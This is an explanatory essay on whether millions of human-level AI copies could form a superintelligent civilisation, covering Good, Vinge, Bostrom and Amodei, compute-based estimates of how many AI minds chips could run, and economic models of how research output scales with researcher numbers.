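# How capable could a civilisation of human-level AI minds become, and how can its limits be judged?

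## What is being claimed about a civilisation of human-level AI minds?

In its plain form, the claim is that millions of artificial intelligence (AI) systems could change what a civilisation can do even if none of them is smarter than a very able person. The claim has taken several forms since the 1960s. It rests on the fact that an AI system is a computer program, so anyone with a working copy can make more if there is hardware to run them. The claim's unit is the human-equivalent mind, an AI system that does cognitive work about as well as one very able person, at any speed. Each running process of such a system is a copy, or instance. A copy that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and sometimes exchanging messages with other copies, is an agent.

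The argument starts from the scarcity of human brain power. People have produced every invention and theory so far, and in the short essay *Superintelligence* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom judged that human brain power is arguably the main limit on how fast civilisation develops. It also grows slowly, since raising and training an engineer takes more than twenty years. If a program could do the engineer's thinking, the supply of engineering thought would depend on chips and electricity instead. Two steps in this argument are open to doubt. A given field may already have all the brain power it can use and be waiting for experiments, money or permission. And a million minds may produce far less than a million times the work of one, because they have to divide the work and combine the results.

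### From Good's machine to a country of geniuses

The British mathematician I. J. Good came close to the claim in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He expected intelligent machines to link up and act as one, with an advantage over human committees, whose members have only the slow medium of speech. If the links were tight enough, he thought, it would be "a matter of definition whether we had one machine or several". In a note, he also wondered whether a brain with too many neurons, real or artificial, might run into organisational problems it could not overcome, much as firms and countries can grow too large, though he preferred other explanations of why people are not more intelligent.

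Good's better-known argument depends on the quality of a single mind rather than the number of minds. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) imagines a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century, and in the earlier essay he had guessed 1978.

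Much of the later argument relies on a distinction made by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), which quotes Good's passage at length. Vinge used "weak superhumanity" for a human-equivalent mind that merely runs faster. He thought even this would matter, because a prisoner who thought a million times faster than his jailers would, over years of his own time, come up with advice that happened to set him free. "Strong superhumanity" meant more than greater speed. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand subjective years, would produce any human insight. He complained that most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak kind, when the strong kind was the better guide to what would happen. The dog analogy shows only that speed is useless to some minds for some purposes. Vinge had an intuition, but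 no evidence, that human minds are limited in the same way compared with some higher kind of mind.

Bostrom supplied the vocabulary that most writers now use, in a book of 2014 that shares its main title with his essay. His definitions, which EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence* and its companion entries *Collective superintelligence* and *Quality superintelligence* record, pick out three forms:

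- A speed superintelligence can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of a large number of smaller intellects, whose joint performance across many very general domains vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system.
- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a typical human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent.

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, compares these to the ways a baker can improve: baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones. It also explains why speed and numbers are not interchangeable. Someone who thinks and works ten times faster will find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching side by side will find it only a little sooner than one. A collective does well when people can split a task into parts and work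 on them at the same time, but its members have to spend effort communicating.

The claim about human-equivalent minds covers speed and numbers but not quality. Bostrom held that the three forms of superintelligence differ in "direct reach", the tasks each is suited to, but share the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually build the others. A large enough population of human-equivalent minds might therefore invent a better mind, but that is a separate claim and needs its own evidence. Anyone who answers objections to the power of numbers by saying that the copies would design something cleverer is no longer defending the claim about a civilisation of human-level minds.

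The version that reached the most people was *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024 by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei described a "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can use a computer in every way a remote worker can, and can carry out tasks lasting hours, days or weeks without supervision. The hardware that trained it could run millions of instances, working separately or together, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He rejected both the idea that such a country would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little.

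In January 2026, Amodei restated his picture of a civilisation of AI minds as a security problem in *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Fortune (2026) reported as an appeal to American policymakers and industry. He asked readers to imagine 50 million people, each much more capable than any Nobel laureate, statesman or technologist, appearing somewhere in the world around 2027. He gave them a time advantage of only ten to one, although he wrote that AI systems can operate hundreds of times faster than people.

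Amodei's claim is much stronger than the plain one. His minds are more able than the best people as well as more numerous, so whatever the country achieves could come from their ability or their number. Some of his evidence points to ability. He believes that the great enabling discoveries in biology, such as gene editing, could come ten or more times faster with many more talented researchers, partly because a tiny number of people make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that the discoveries depend on skill. This is a reason to want more minds of that rare kind, but it is much weaker evidence that a million merely very able biologists would have the same effect.

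Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) come much closer to the plain claim in *From AGI to ASI* (artificial general intelligence to artificial superintelligence), a Google DeepMind paper published in June 2026 and since revised. They consider millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster thanks to more computing power. They find it hard to argue that this would fall short of superintelligence, even with every individual system still at human level. They offer this as a judgement, without measurements. They treat how to organise such a collective as a separate question, and leave open how much a group of near-identical systems gains from working together.

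| Version | How able is each mind? | How many, and how fast? |
|---|---|---|
| Good, ultraintelligent machine | Far beyond any person at every intellectual activity | One is enough |
| Vinge, weak superhumanity | Human-equivalent | One, run much faster |
| Bostrom, collective superintelligence | "Smaller intellects", level unspecified | A large number |
| Amodei, 2024 | Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields | Millions, at 10 to 100 times human speed |
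| Amodei, 2026 | Much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner | 50 million, taking ten actions for each human one |
| Genewein and colleagues, scaled-up AGI | Roughly the median person | Millions or billions, orders of magnitude faster |

### What digital minds can do that people cannot

A population of AI copies would differ from a human population of the same size even if each copy were exactly as clever as a person. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital intelligence, all of which grow with computing power.

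Lossless replication matters most for the plain claim. Everything an AI system has learned is stored as numbers, which a computer can copy exactly, so the copy has the original's memories as well as its design. A hospital that wants a second surgeon has to train one from the beginning, but an operator who has spent great effort preparing one specialist instance could start ten thousand more that afternoon and shut them down when the work ran out, with nothing lost. The operator can also save an instance, pause it for any length of time and resume it where it stopped. Nor is the system tied to particular hardware. It can move to a faster or more economical machine, in some cases perhaps while it is running.

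Speed of input and speed of internal processing are separate. Current language models, the text-trained systems behind today's chatbots, can take in several books in seconds. Engineers can speed up internal processing by running each step of a computation faster or by running more steps side by side. The reading-group guide repeats Bostrom's figures that components run ten million times faster than neurons and that signals travel between them about two million times faster. But a whole mind need not speed up in proportion, since it may take many more component steps to reach a thought. AI minds could also differ from human ones in working memory. Today's systems have already memorised large parts of the internet, and Genewein and colleagues doubt that this is near the technical ceiling.

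The last advantage, which has no human counterpart, is that AI systems can share experience directly. People pass on experience by describing it, and most of it gets lost. An AI system's inputs and outputs are a record that other systems can store, replay and train on. Identical instances can also share the learning itself. Each works out from its own experience how its internal numbers should change, the system averages those changes, and every copy adopts the result. In principle, a million copies could each do a different day's work and all learn from every one of those days. Genewein and colleagues caution that a recording of someone else's decisions can lack the causal information a learner needs to make good decisions itself.

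Genewein and colleagues also name some disadvantages. Analog computation, in which physical quantities stand directly for values, may use less energy than digital computation. They also report an argument by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence that people's limited communication bandwidth is useful because it forces them to build deep models and compact abstractions, which a machine with plenty of bandwidth might never need to form. Training on human writing seems to pass on some of those abstractions, though Genewein and colleagues do not claim it passes on enough.

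Only part of this holds today. AI models are routinely copied and paused, but they do not routinely learn on the job. The usual method leaves a model's internal numbers fixed after training, and continual learning remains a recognised weakness. A copy of a present-day model has only what the original learned in training and any notes available to it, which is less than the "lifetime experience" of the theoretical case.

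### Where AGI ends and ASI begins

Genewein and colleagues define AGI as performing at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Since current models already outdo people in many respects, they expect the first system to reach that level to be superhuman at many things from the start. A system that performed at expert level, but no higher, across a broad set of tasks would fall between their AGI and their ASI, though they grant that it would arguably be a form of superintelligence. The human-equivalent mind belongs roughly in that region, because it is as able as a very able person and so well above the median.

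They set a much higher bar for ASI. The system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work for ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it should finish in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The experts are limited to 2010 technology because they could otherwise spend their ten years building a superintelligence and then hand it the problem, and no machine could ever qualify. The paper's short definition, quoted by Pethokoukis (2026) in *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence*, is looser and refers to thousands of experts over a period of years. Under either definition, a single ASI may consist of millions of instances.

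If there are 50,000 experts, ten years of their work comes to 500,000 person-years. A million copies thinking at human speed would put in that much work within six months, and at ten times human speed they would need less than three weeks. Even a modest population could easily match the experts' hours, but the definition compares results. It stipulates that the experts are well coordinated, whereas someone would have to achieve coordination among the copies. Skill matters too, because median people might never produce what the experts do, even with half a million years of work. Whether many AGIs would amount to one ASI therefore depends on how well work divides among minds and how good each mind has to be, and the definitions leave both questions open.

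Other writers set different thresholds for superintelligence. Good required only that a machine outperform any one person. A petition from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, refers to systems that can significantly outperform "all humans" on essentially all cognitive tasks, which could mean each human separately or everybody combined. In CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, the MIT researcher Max Tegmark gave the example of a cluster of AIs that together are smarter than all eight billion people, which would qualify on either reading. People who disagree about whether human-level copies would add up to superintelligence may have different thresholds in mind.

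### Four meanings of "bounded"

The question of whether such a population's intelligence has an upper bound combines four questions. The search for a new cancer drug can illustrate all four.

A bound may apply to what any physical system could do. No computer can send signals faster than light or erase information without spending energy, and some problems in logic have no general method of solution. Such limits would restrict how exactly any machine could simulate a tumour. They also cap what a population of minds could do, because it is itself a physical system. But Genewein and colleagues, who catalogue these limits, concede that it is hard to work out from them whether a concrete ability, such as curing ageing, is possible.

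A bound may instead apply to a growing number of minds that never get any cleverer. A million competent chemists might eventually find any drug that a far better chemist could find. Or there may be ideas that none of them would ever have, in which case the millionth chemist would add almost nothing and capability would level off far below the physical limit. Vinge's example of a sped-up dog also applies here, if one imagines a great many dogs instead of one fast one.

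Time is also a limit. A population might be able to solve a problem eventually but have no chance of solving it by next year, because some steps of reasoning cannot begin until others have finished. Adding more copies does not shorten that sequence of steps, though running them faster does. A claim that AI minds "could" find the drug therefore means little without a date.

Another limit applies to results in the world rather than in thought. Even if the chemists think of the right molecule on the first morning, they still need cells to grow, patients to enrol and a regulator to agree, so perfect thinking would hardly speed up the outcome. Amodei, though optimistic, counts slow experiments and missing data among the things that intelligence cannot simply replace.

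These limits can lie at very different heights, so we could prove that a ceiling exists and still learn nothing useful if it were a billion times higher than anything people have done. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least for collectives, and they expect diminishing returns or hard limits on computing power to determine where it stops. Their main reason is the digital advantages listed above, which are reasonable grounds for expecting copies to outdo the same number of people but weaker support for any particular estimate of by how much.

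### AI systems in late 2026

Genewein and colleagues say that nobody has yet built AGI, even in their median-human sense, because current models are superhuman in many respects but still not general enough. The strongest systems can nonetheless do remarkable things when given a lot of computing power. Their examples include a proof about the breakdown of solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts generated in a single batch, many of them in a form that a computer can check. AI systems have also translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and found and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Genewein and colleagues list continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning as clear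 weaknesses. Experts still disagree about how long further progress will take. CBS News reported in September 2026 that superintelligence does not yet exist, and that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks it could emerge within one to ten years. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told CBS that today's systems are "nowhere near" the general capabilities of humans.

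## How many AI minds could run at once, and how fast?

No present AI system matches a human mind in every respect, but we can estimate how many copies of one that did could run on a given stock of chips. The simplest estimate starts from the chips used for training. Training a large model takes far more hardware than running one copy of it, so a company that has just finished training a model already has the chips to run a great many copies.

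### From the cost of training to a number of minds

Language models read and write text in tokens, pieces averaging about three-quarters of a word. To produce one token, a model does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each of its active parameters, the internal numbers used in that step. A model with N active parameters therefore needs about 2N operations per token. Training takes about three times as many operations per token, because the computer also has to calculate how each parameter should change. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations.

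Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, and generating one token takes about 2N. Dividing 6ND by 2N gives 3D, so in the time that training took, the same hardware could generate about three times as many tokens as the model trained on. This ratio doesn't depend on the model's size, because a model ten times larger needs ten times the hardware to train on the same data in the same time, and each copy also needs ten times as much to run.

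Suppose that D is 30 trillion tokens and that training lasted 100 days. The hardware could then generate 90 trillion tokens in another 100 days (8.64 million seconds), or about 10 million tokens a second. If a human-equivalent mind needs 10 tokens a second, the hardware could run about a million minds at once.

The assumed rate of ten tokens a second is reasonable if a token of machine text is worth a token of human thought. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, an October 2025 analysis by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, assumes that people think at about 380 words a minute. That is 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, or 8.3 a second, which would raise the estimate from one million to 1.25 million.

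Models often need many more tokens than that because they write out long reasoning before they answer. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens to do what takes a person an hour, based on software tasks from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. At that rate, matching one person takes about 28 to 280 tokens a second, and the number of minds falls from a million to between 37,000 and 375,000.

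The calculation also assumes that chips do as much useful arithmetic per second when generating text as when training. They usually do less, because they spend much of their time fetching numbers from memory. Epoch assumed that OpenAI's chips achieve 5% to 30% of their peak speed when running models. If chips reached 40% of peak in training and 10% in generation, the number of minds would fall to a quarter of the calculated figure.

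Chips can also run out of memory before they run out of arithmetic capacity. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, has about 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for each token, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*. The chips still have to hold all 1.6 trillion in memory. Copies running on the same chips can share the parameters, but each copy also needs its own KV cache, which stores intermediate results for the text it is working on. This cache grows with the length of the text, and agents work with very long texts. When SemiAnalysis replayed real coding sessions, the median request had 88,000 tokens of input and 413 tokens of output, and one request in ten had more than 272,000 tokens of input. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) notes that the balance between arithmetic and memory differs substantially with the model and the use,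 so no single correction will fit every population of agents.

| Assumption | Minds on the training hardware |
|---|---|
| 10 tokens a second for each mind | 1 million |
| Epoch AI's human thinking pace, 8.3 tokens a second | 1.25 million |
| GPT-5's use of tokens on METR's tasks | 37,000 to 375,000 |
| 10 tokens a second, chips a quarter as productive as in training | 260,000 |
| GPT-5's use of tokens, chips a quarter as productive as in training | 9,000 to 94,000 |

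These answers differ by a factor of more than a hundred, although they all describe the same chips. Even the lowest would match a large company's workforce, particularly since each copy could work all 168 hours of the week, slightly more than four people working 40 hours each.

### Why speed is harder to buy than numbers

The same 10 million tokens a second could support a million minds at human pace or 10,000 minds at a hundred times human pace. In theory, both populations would do the same amount of thinking. The smaller one would finish a long chain of reasoning sooner, but it would be harder to build.

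A model generates tokens one after another, and the chips must fetch its parameters from memory for each one. If a thousand copies run side by side, one fetch can serve all of them, so an extra copy adds little time until the chips run short of memory or arithmetic capacity. A single copy cannot share a fetch among its own successive tokens, because it needs each token before it can begin the next. Engineers can speed it up by splitting the model across more chips, so that each has less to fetch, but the chips must then exchange results for every token, which takes time. They can also use a smaller model or buy specialised chips with faster memory.

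AA-AgentPerf, a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, measures the trade-off between speed and number of minds by recording the most agents a system can serve at speeds users would accept. For the version that uses DeepSeek V4 Pro, the chipmaker NVIDIA lists three minimum speeds, each with its own count: 30, 100 and 300 tokens a second for each agent. If human pace is 10 tokens a second, the fastest setting is 30 times human speed, which is within the 10 to 100 times that Amodei gave his country of geniuses. But if each mind used as many tokens as GPT-5 did on METR's tasks, 300 tokens a second would be only one to eleven times human speed, though a mind that needed fewer tokens would be faster on the same chips.

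AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies of an AI at 50 times human thinking speed, or 500 words a second. That is as much raw thought as 50 million copies at human pace. The speed is more than twice that of the fastest AgentPerf setting, and the forecast relied mostly on specialised chips to reach it. The forecast concerned superintelligent systems and depended on large gains in algorithmic efficiency, so it is weak evidence about how many human-equivalent minds could run at that speed today.

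### Estimates from 2022 to 2026

Some early estimates were very large. In a 2022 essay, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the foundation Open Philanthropy, argued that whoever created the first human-level AI could use the computing power that created it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. His figure depended on a forecast that used the human brain as a benchmark and predicted an enormous training run. By the token arithmetic above, running 300 million copies for a year would correspond to training on about 30 quadrillion tokens, a thousand times the 30 trillion in the worked example. His estimate was so high mainly because he assumed much more hardware.

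Other estimates start from particular models. *Counting AGIs* quotes an estimate that the chips used to train GPT-4 could run about 300,000 copies of it, each producing 10 words a second, and that the chips used to train GPT-5 could run 3 million copies of GPT-5. The estimate follows the same logic as the 3D rule.

Epoch AI's digital workers analysis estimated the daily token output of the chips OpenAI used to serve customers, excluding those used for training. It made one estimate from hardware and another from usage. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s, a widely used NVIDIA chip, and GPT-5 needed an estimated 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so the chips could produce 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. The usage estimate was about 20 trillion, based on ChatGPT sending about 4 billion messages a day at an assumed 4,000 tokens each, with other programs adding a quarter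 more. Epoch combined the two estimates into a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

Assuming 240,000 tokens for each human working day gives 80 million workers. Using the number of tokens GPT-5 would need to match a day's work on METR's tasks gives 2.4 to 24 million. Epoch's combined estimate was 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Epoch also divided OpenAI's computing power by an estimate of the brain's, which gave only about 100,000 workers. Nobody knows how many operations a second the brain performs, so this lower figure is no more reliable than the others, but it shows how much the result depends on the choice of conversion.

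A year later, Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how many agents the world's new chips could run. The supply of high-bandwidth memory limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make, so Li and Bye used projected memory shipments from 2025 through 2027 to estimate the number of chips, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the result is 33 to 171 million agents at once, if they use the most capable models. Running continuously, these agents would work as many hours as roughly 140 to 700 million full-time employees. By comparison, the United States has an estimated 100 million knowledge workers.

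These figures describe what the hardware could do if agents had all of it and enough work to fill it. Li and Bye point out that data centre construction could delay the chips' use, and their revenue estimate assumed that only 20% of the computing power would serve paying customers. That share would run about 7 to 34 million agents. A single operator would not control them all either, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025.

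Laboratories report far smaller populations. In September 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at a time on one of its platforms, roughly a thousandth of the low end of the range for 2027. However, that platform is only part of one company's activity, and its agent count is weak evidence of how many agents the company's chips could support.

### How quickly the population could grow

Genewein and colleagues project growth in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Over the past decade or longer, the computing power that a dollar buys has multiplied by about 1.5 each year, spending on hardware by about 2.5, and the efficiency of algorithms by about 3. Together, these multiply effective compute by 11.25 a year, which Genewein and colleagues round down to 10. If all this growth went into running more copies of the same model, an operator with 1,000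 copies would have 100 million after five years.

They also consider a slower case, in which the growth in spending does not last. Better hardware and algorithms would still cut the cost of a fixed AI task at least fourfold each year, so a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years, $15,000 in eight and just under $1,000 in ten. On a constant budget, the 1,000 copies would become about a million in five years. The faster case ends with a hundred times as many, almost entirely because companies keep multiplying their spending.

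Funding is the least certain part of the projection. Epoch AI's *Publications* page reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion at an annual rate, and that its spending is growing fourfold a year. After five more years of such growth, it would spend about $40 trillion a year, more than the annual output of the United States. Even if spending grew only 2.5 times a year, it would reach nearly $4 trillion. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that leading laboratories could expand quickly for a few more years, but that growth after that would require an economic transformation. AI agents might bring that about, but a forecast that relies on this has to assume that they are already doing a great deal of valuable work.

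The supply of AI chips is still growing, but more slowly than at its peak. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, reports that total capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, slightly below the 3.75 that the first two factors of Genewein and colleagues imply. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, compared with roughly 6 times in 2023. They see some signs of further slowing since 2024, but these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips.

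Growth in raw computing power may understate growth in the number of agents that AI chips can run. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times, while 8-bit computing capacity, a common measure of raw arithmetic, grew only 2.6 times. The Russian trade article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) attributes most of the difference to NVIDIA's new Blackwell chips, whose memory and connections suit long agent sessions. By Epoch's modelling, one of these chips, the GB300, can do the agent work of eight older H200s, but the next generation will do only about 2.2 times as much as the GB300, so growth is likely to slow. In a test with one large model, the GB300 delivered only about half of what Epoch had modelled. NVIDIA's own figures, reported by Wccftech, show a much larger gap between the two chips, with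 57.5 agents per GB300 against 1.4 per H200, a ratio of about 41. The H200's low score may be partly because the test, AgentPerf, counts only agents that run fast enough.

It is uncertain which physical shortage will matter most. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel lists logic chips, memory and power as the bottlenecks. He expects the main constraint by 2030 to be ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips. He does not think power will hold back growth in the United States. Physics also limits computation, but shortages of factories and money will slow the growth of the AI population long before it reaches those limits.

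Better models may also need more computing power for each mind. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimates that the chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 to 60 million agents with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but 1.9 billion with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An operator who chooses the more capable model, Claude Fable 5, therefore gets 30 to 60 times fewer agents. Genewein and colleagues accept that more advanced systems might need much more computing power, and that competition, such as that between attackers and defenders of computer networks, could force people to use them. Laboratories could also use new hardware for research or simulations instead of running more minds.

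This is a serious objection to forecasts in which the minds keep improving as they multiply, but a weaker one to the plain claim, which needs only minds of a fixed ability. Stewart reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by a factor of about 13 each year for the past three years. The first human-equivalent minds might be so expensive that a company could run only a few thousand. If the trend continued, the same budget would pay for about 13 times as many after one year and about 170 times as many after two. But part of the past fall in prices came from competition between suppliers, which cannot keep lowering prices at the same rate indefinitely.

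### What a count of tokens leaves out

None of these estimates measures finished work, because a token can be part of a good idea, a repeated mistake or a page the agent has already read several times. In *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, Downing (2026) reports that agents used 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, while human users used 1.4 trillion. Most of the agents' tokens were material they were rereading. In the coding sessions that SemiAnalysis replayed, the median input was more than 200 times longer than the median output, so the estimated size of an agent population depends heavily on whether one counts the tokens agents read or only those they write.

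Epoch AI checked its estimate of 19 trillion tokens a day for OpenAI against a figure of about 35 trillion for Google. The OpenAI estimate was for tokens generated, whereas Epoch's note describes the Google figure as tokens "processed", which may include a large amount of input. The comparison therefore offers less support for the estimate than the similar totals suggest. The conversion from tokens to human work also varies by task. By Epoch's measure of human thinking, GPT-5 translates a text with far fewer tokens than a person would need, but it cannot do some other jobs with any number of tokens.

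For this reason, Epoch applied its figure of 7 million workers only to tasks that AI systems could already perform, and said that OpenAI could not do the jobs of 7 million people. Li and Bye likewise compared hours and warned that the quality of agents' work varies. A year after the digital workers estimate, Stewart reported that, in Epoch's newest test, leading models could not yet automate AI research. This objection would matter much less for human-equivalent minds, but one would still have to find out how many tokens such a mind needed.

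Comparing the cost of completed tasks avoids some of the difficulty. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 could do an hour's debugging for $1 to $10, while a software engineer might charge $50 to $100. This comparison accounts for wasted tokens as well as useful ones, as long as the model finishes the job. It doesn't cover tasks the model fails, or show whether a million such workers on one research problem would get much further than a thousand.

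## How much faster does discovery go when there are more researchers?

Human history is the longest record of what happens when a population of minds grows. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, modelled this history from two premises. As Collins (2013) explains in *Population, technological progress and the evolution of innovative potential*, a larger population has more ideas, and everyone can use an idea once one person has had it. For most of history, technology also limited population, because a better way of growing food soon led to more people and left them no richer. A large population would therefore invent quickly, and its inventions would feed more people, who would invent more quickly still. The population's growth rate should then be proportional to its size.

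The figures in DeLong (1998) fit this loosely. From 10,000 BC to 1000 BC, the world's population rose from about 4 million to 50 million, or less than 0.03% a year. It grew about 0.2% a year between 1500 and 1750, and nearly 0.7% between 1900 and 1950, when there were around 2 billion people. There are exceptions, such as the first thousand years AD, when growth was slower than in the thousand years before even though there were more people. Kremer calculated that the growth rate stayed roughly proportional to population until 1950.

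Better technology also causes population growth, so to test whether larger populations speed up technological change, Kremer compared societies that could not learn from one another, such as those separated by rising seas at the end of the last ice age. Technology advanced faster in the societies that started with more people. But there are only a handful of such cases, and the societies also differed in climate, crops and animals.

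People with modern bodies have existed for about 200,000 years, and *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture* recounts that their technology hardly changed for almost all of that time. Even if modern brains are only 40,000 years old, which is controversial, people had them for tens of thousands of years while making very little progress. Better brains therefore probably explain little of what people have achieved in the last 10,000 years. This is good evidence that a civilisation of human-level minds can become enormously more capable while each mind stays about as able as before.

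### The collective brain

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and his colleagues use the term "collective brain" for the idea that a group's technology depends on how many people learn from one another, as well as on how clever each person is. In a 2004 study of Tasmania, Henrich proposed that learners copy the best toolmaker they know, and that most do slightly worse but a few do better. A large group has more learners who do better in each generation, so its skills improve. A small group has too few to make up for the losses, and complicated tools disappear. Henrich thought this explained why the Tasmanians stopped making some of their ancestors' tools after the sea cut them off from Australia. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd (2010) compared ten societies in Oceania and found that the larger ones had more kinds of fishing tools, and more complicated ones.

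Krist Vaesen and colleagues (2016) disputed this explanation, arguing that the models depend on unrealistic assumptions about how people learn. They also argued that the evidence from hunter-gatherers is mixed, and that the environment often predicts a group's tools better than its population size does. Supporters of the collective brain reply that the relevant number is how many people are in contact with one another. That number is hard to estimate for a society that traded with its neighbours, and a sample of ten societies is too small to settle the matter.

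Henrich's mechanism would work differently for AI. Copying a program loses nothing, so a small population of AI minds would not forget its skills as the Tasmanians may have done. But the mechanism's gains come from learners who happen to do something different, and copies of the same AI may act very much alike.

### The idea production equation

Economists usually describe the link between researchers and discovery with one equation:

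dA/dt = δ L^λ A^φ

Here A is the stock of knowledge. In practice, economists measure it by something a field is trying to improve, such as the density of computer chips. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the speed at which A grows. L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that sets the units. Most of the disagreement is about the two exponents, λ and φ.

The exponent λ measures how much faster progress goes when there are more researchers. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of progress. At λ = 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers, because some duplicate one another's work or get in one another's way.

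The exponent φ describes how existing knowledge affects the next discovery. If φ is negative, the easy ideas have already been found, and each further unit of knowledge takes more work than the last. If φ is positive, old discoveries make new ones easier, as the microscope did for biologists. But if φ is below 1, this help grows more slowly than knowledge does, so a fixed number of researchers will produce a smaller percentage improvement each year. Economists say ideas are getting harder to find whenever φ is below 1. In the simplest version of Kremer's model, both exponents equal 1.

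Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared research effort with the growth it produced across various industries, products and firms. Everywhere they looked, effort was rising substantially while each researcher produced less growth. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of chip density about every two years. Keeping up that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), which covered a draft of the paper, puts the decline in research productivity at about 6.8% a year, so the chip industry has to double its research effort about every ten years to keep the same rate of growth.

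Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on the work, objects to the word "harder". Chip density had doubled 25 times since the early 1970s, making chips about 32 million times denser. The comment argues that it is unsurprising to need 25 times as many researchers, the figure it uses, to double a number that large. By this count, each researcher adds more than a million times as much density in a year as one did in the early 1970s. Both descriptions fit the equation with φ between 0 and 1, because each researcher now adds more density than before but raises it by a smaller percentage.

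The chip figures determine the ratio of λ to 1 − φ, but not the value of either exponent. Percentage growth stays steady only if L^λ rises as fast as A^(1−φ). Density doubled 25 times while research effort doubled between four and five times, so λ must be five or six times as large as 1 − φ. A field with λ = 1 and φ = 0.8 would fit, as would one with λ = 0.5 and φ = 0.9. These two fields can have the same history while the number of researchers grows steadily, but they would behave very differently if that number suddenly rose a thousandfold.

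### A century's work with a thousand times the researchers

Suppose that a fixed number of researchers would take a century to reach some level of knowledge. With L constant, rearranging the equation gives the time they need as

T = (1 / δL^λ) × ∫ A^(−φ) dA

The integral runs from the starting level of knowledge to the final one, so the number of researchers doesn't change its value. If adding researchers multiplies L^λ by some factor, the time is therefore divided by the same factor, whatever the value of φ. At λ = 1, a thousand times as many researchers finish the century's work in a thousandth of the time, or about five weeks. At λ = 0.5, they are only about 32 times as fast and take about 3.2 years.

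| λ | Twice the researchers | A thousand times | A million times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 84 years | 18 years | 3.2 years |
| 0.5 | 71 years | 3.2 years | 5 weeks |
| 0.75 | 59 years | 7 months | 28 hours |
| 1 | 50 years | 5 weeks | 53 minutes |
| 1.4 | 38 years | 2.3 days | 13 seconds |

The longest time is little more than double the shortest with twice the researchers, but about 2,800 times the shortest with a thousand times as many. A small error in λ that would be hard to notice in historical data can therefore lead to an enormous error in the time predicted for a large population of AI minds.

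The historical data cover much smaller changes. Chip research took more than four decades to grow 18-fold. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that economists have checked these models against growth of a few percent a year, far below what an explosion of AI researchers would involve. At λ = 1.4, the formula implies that a population a million times its present size would do a century of science in 13 seconds. That is impossible, so the formula must fail well before the population gets that large, and it may fail much earlier.

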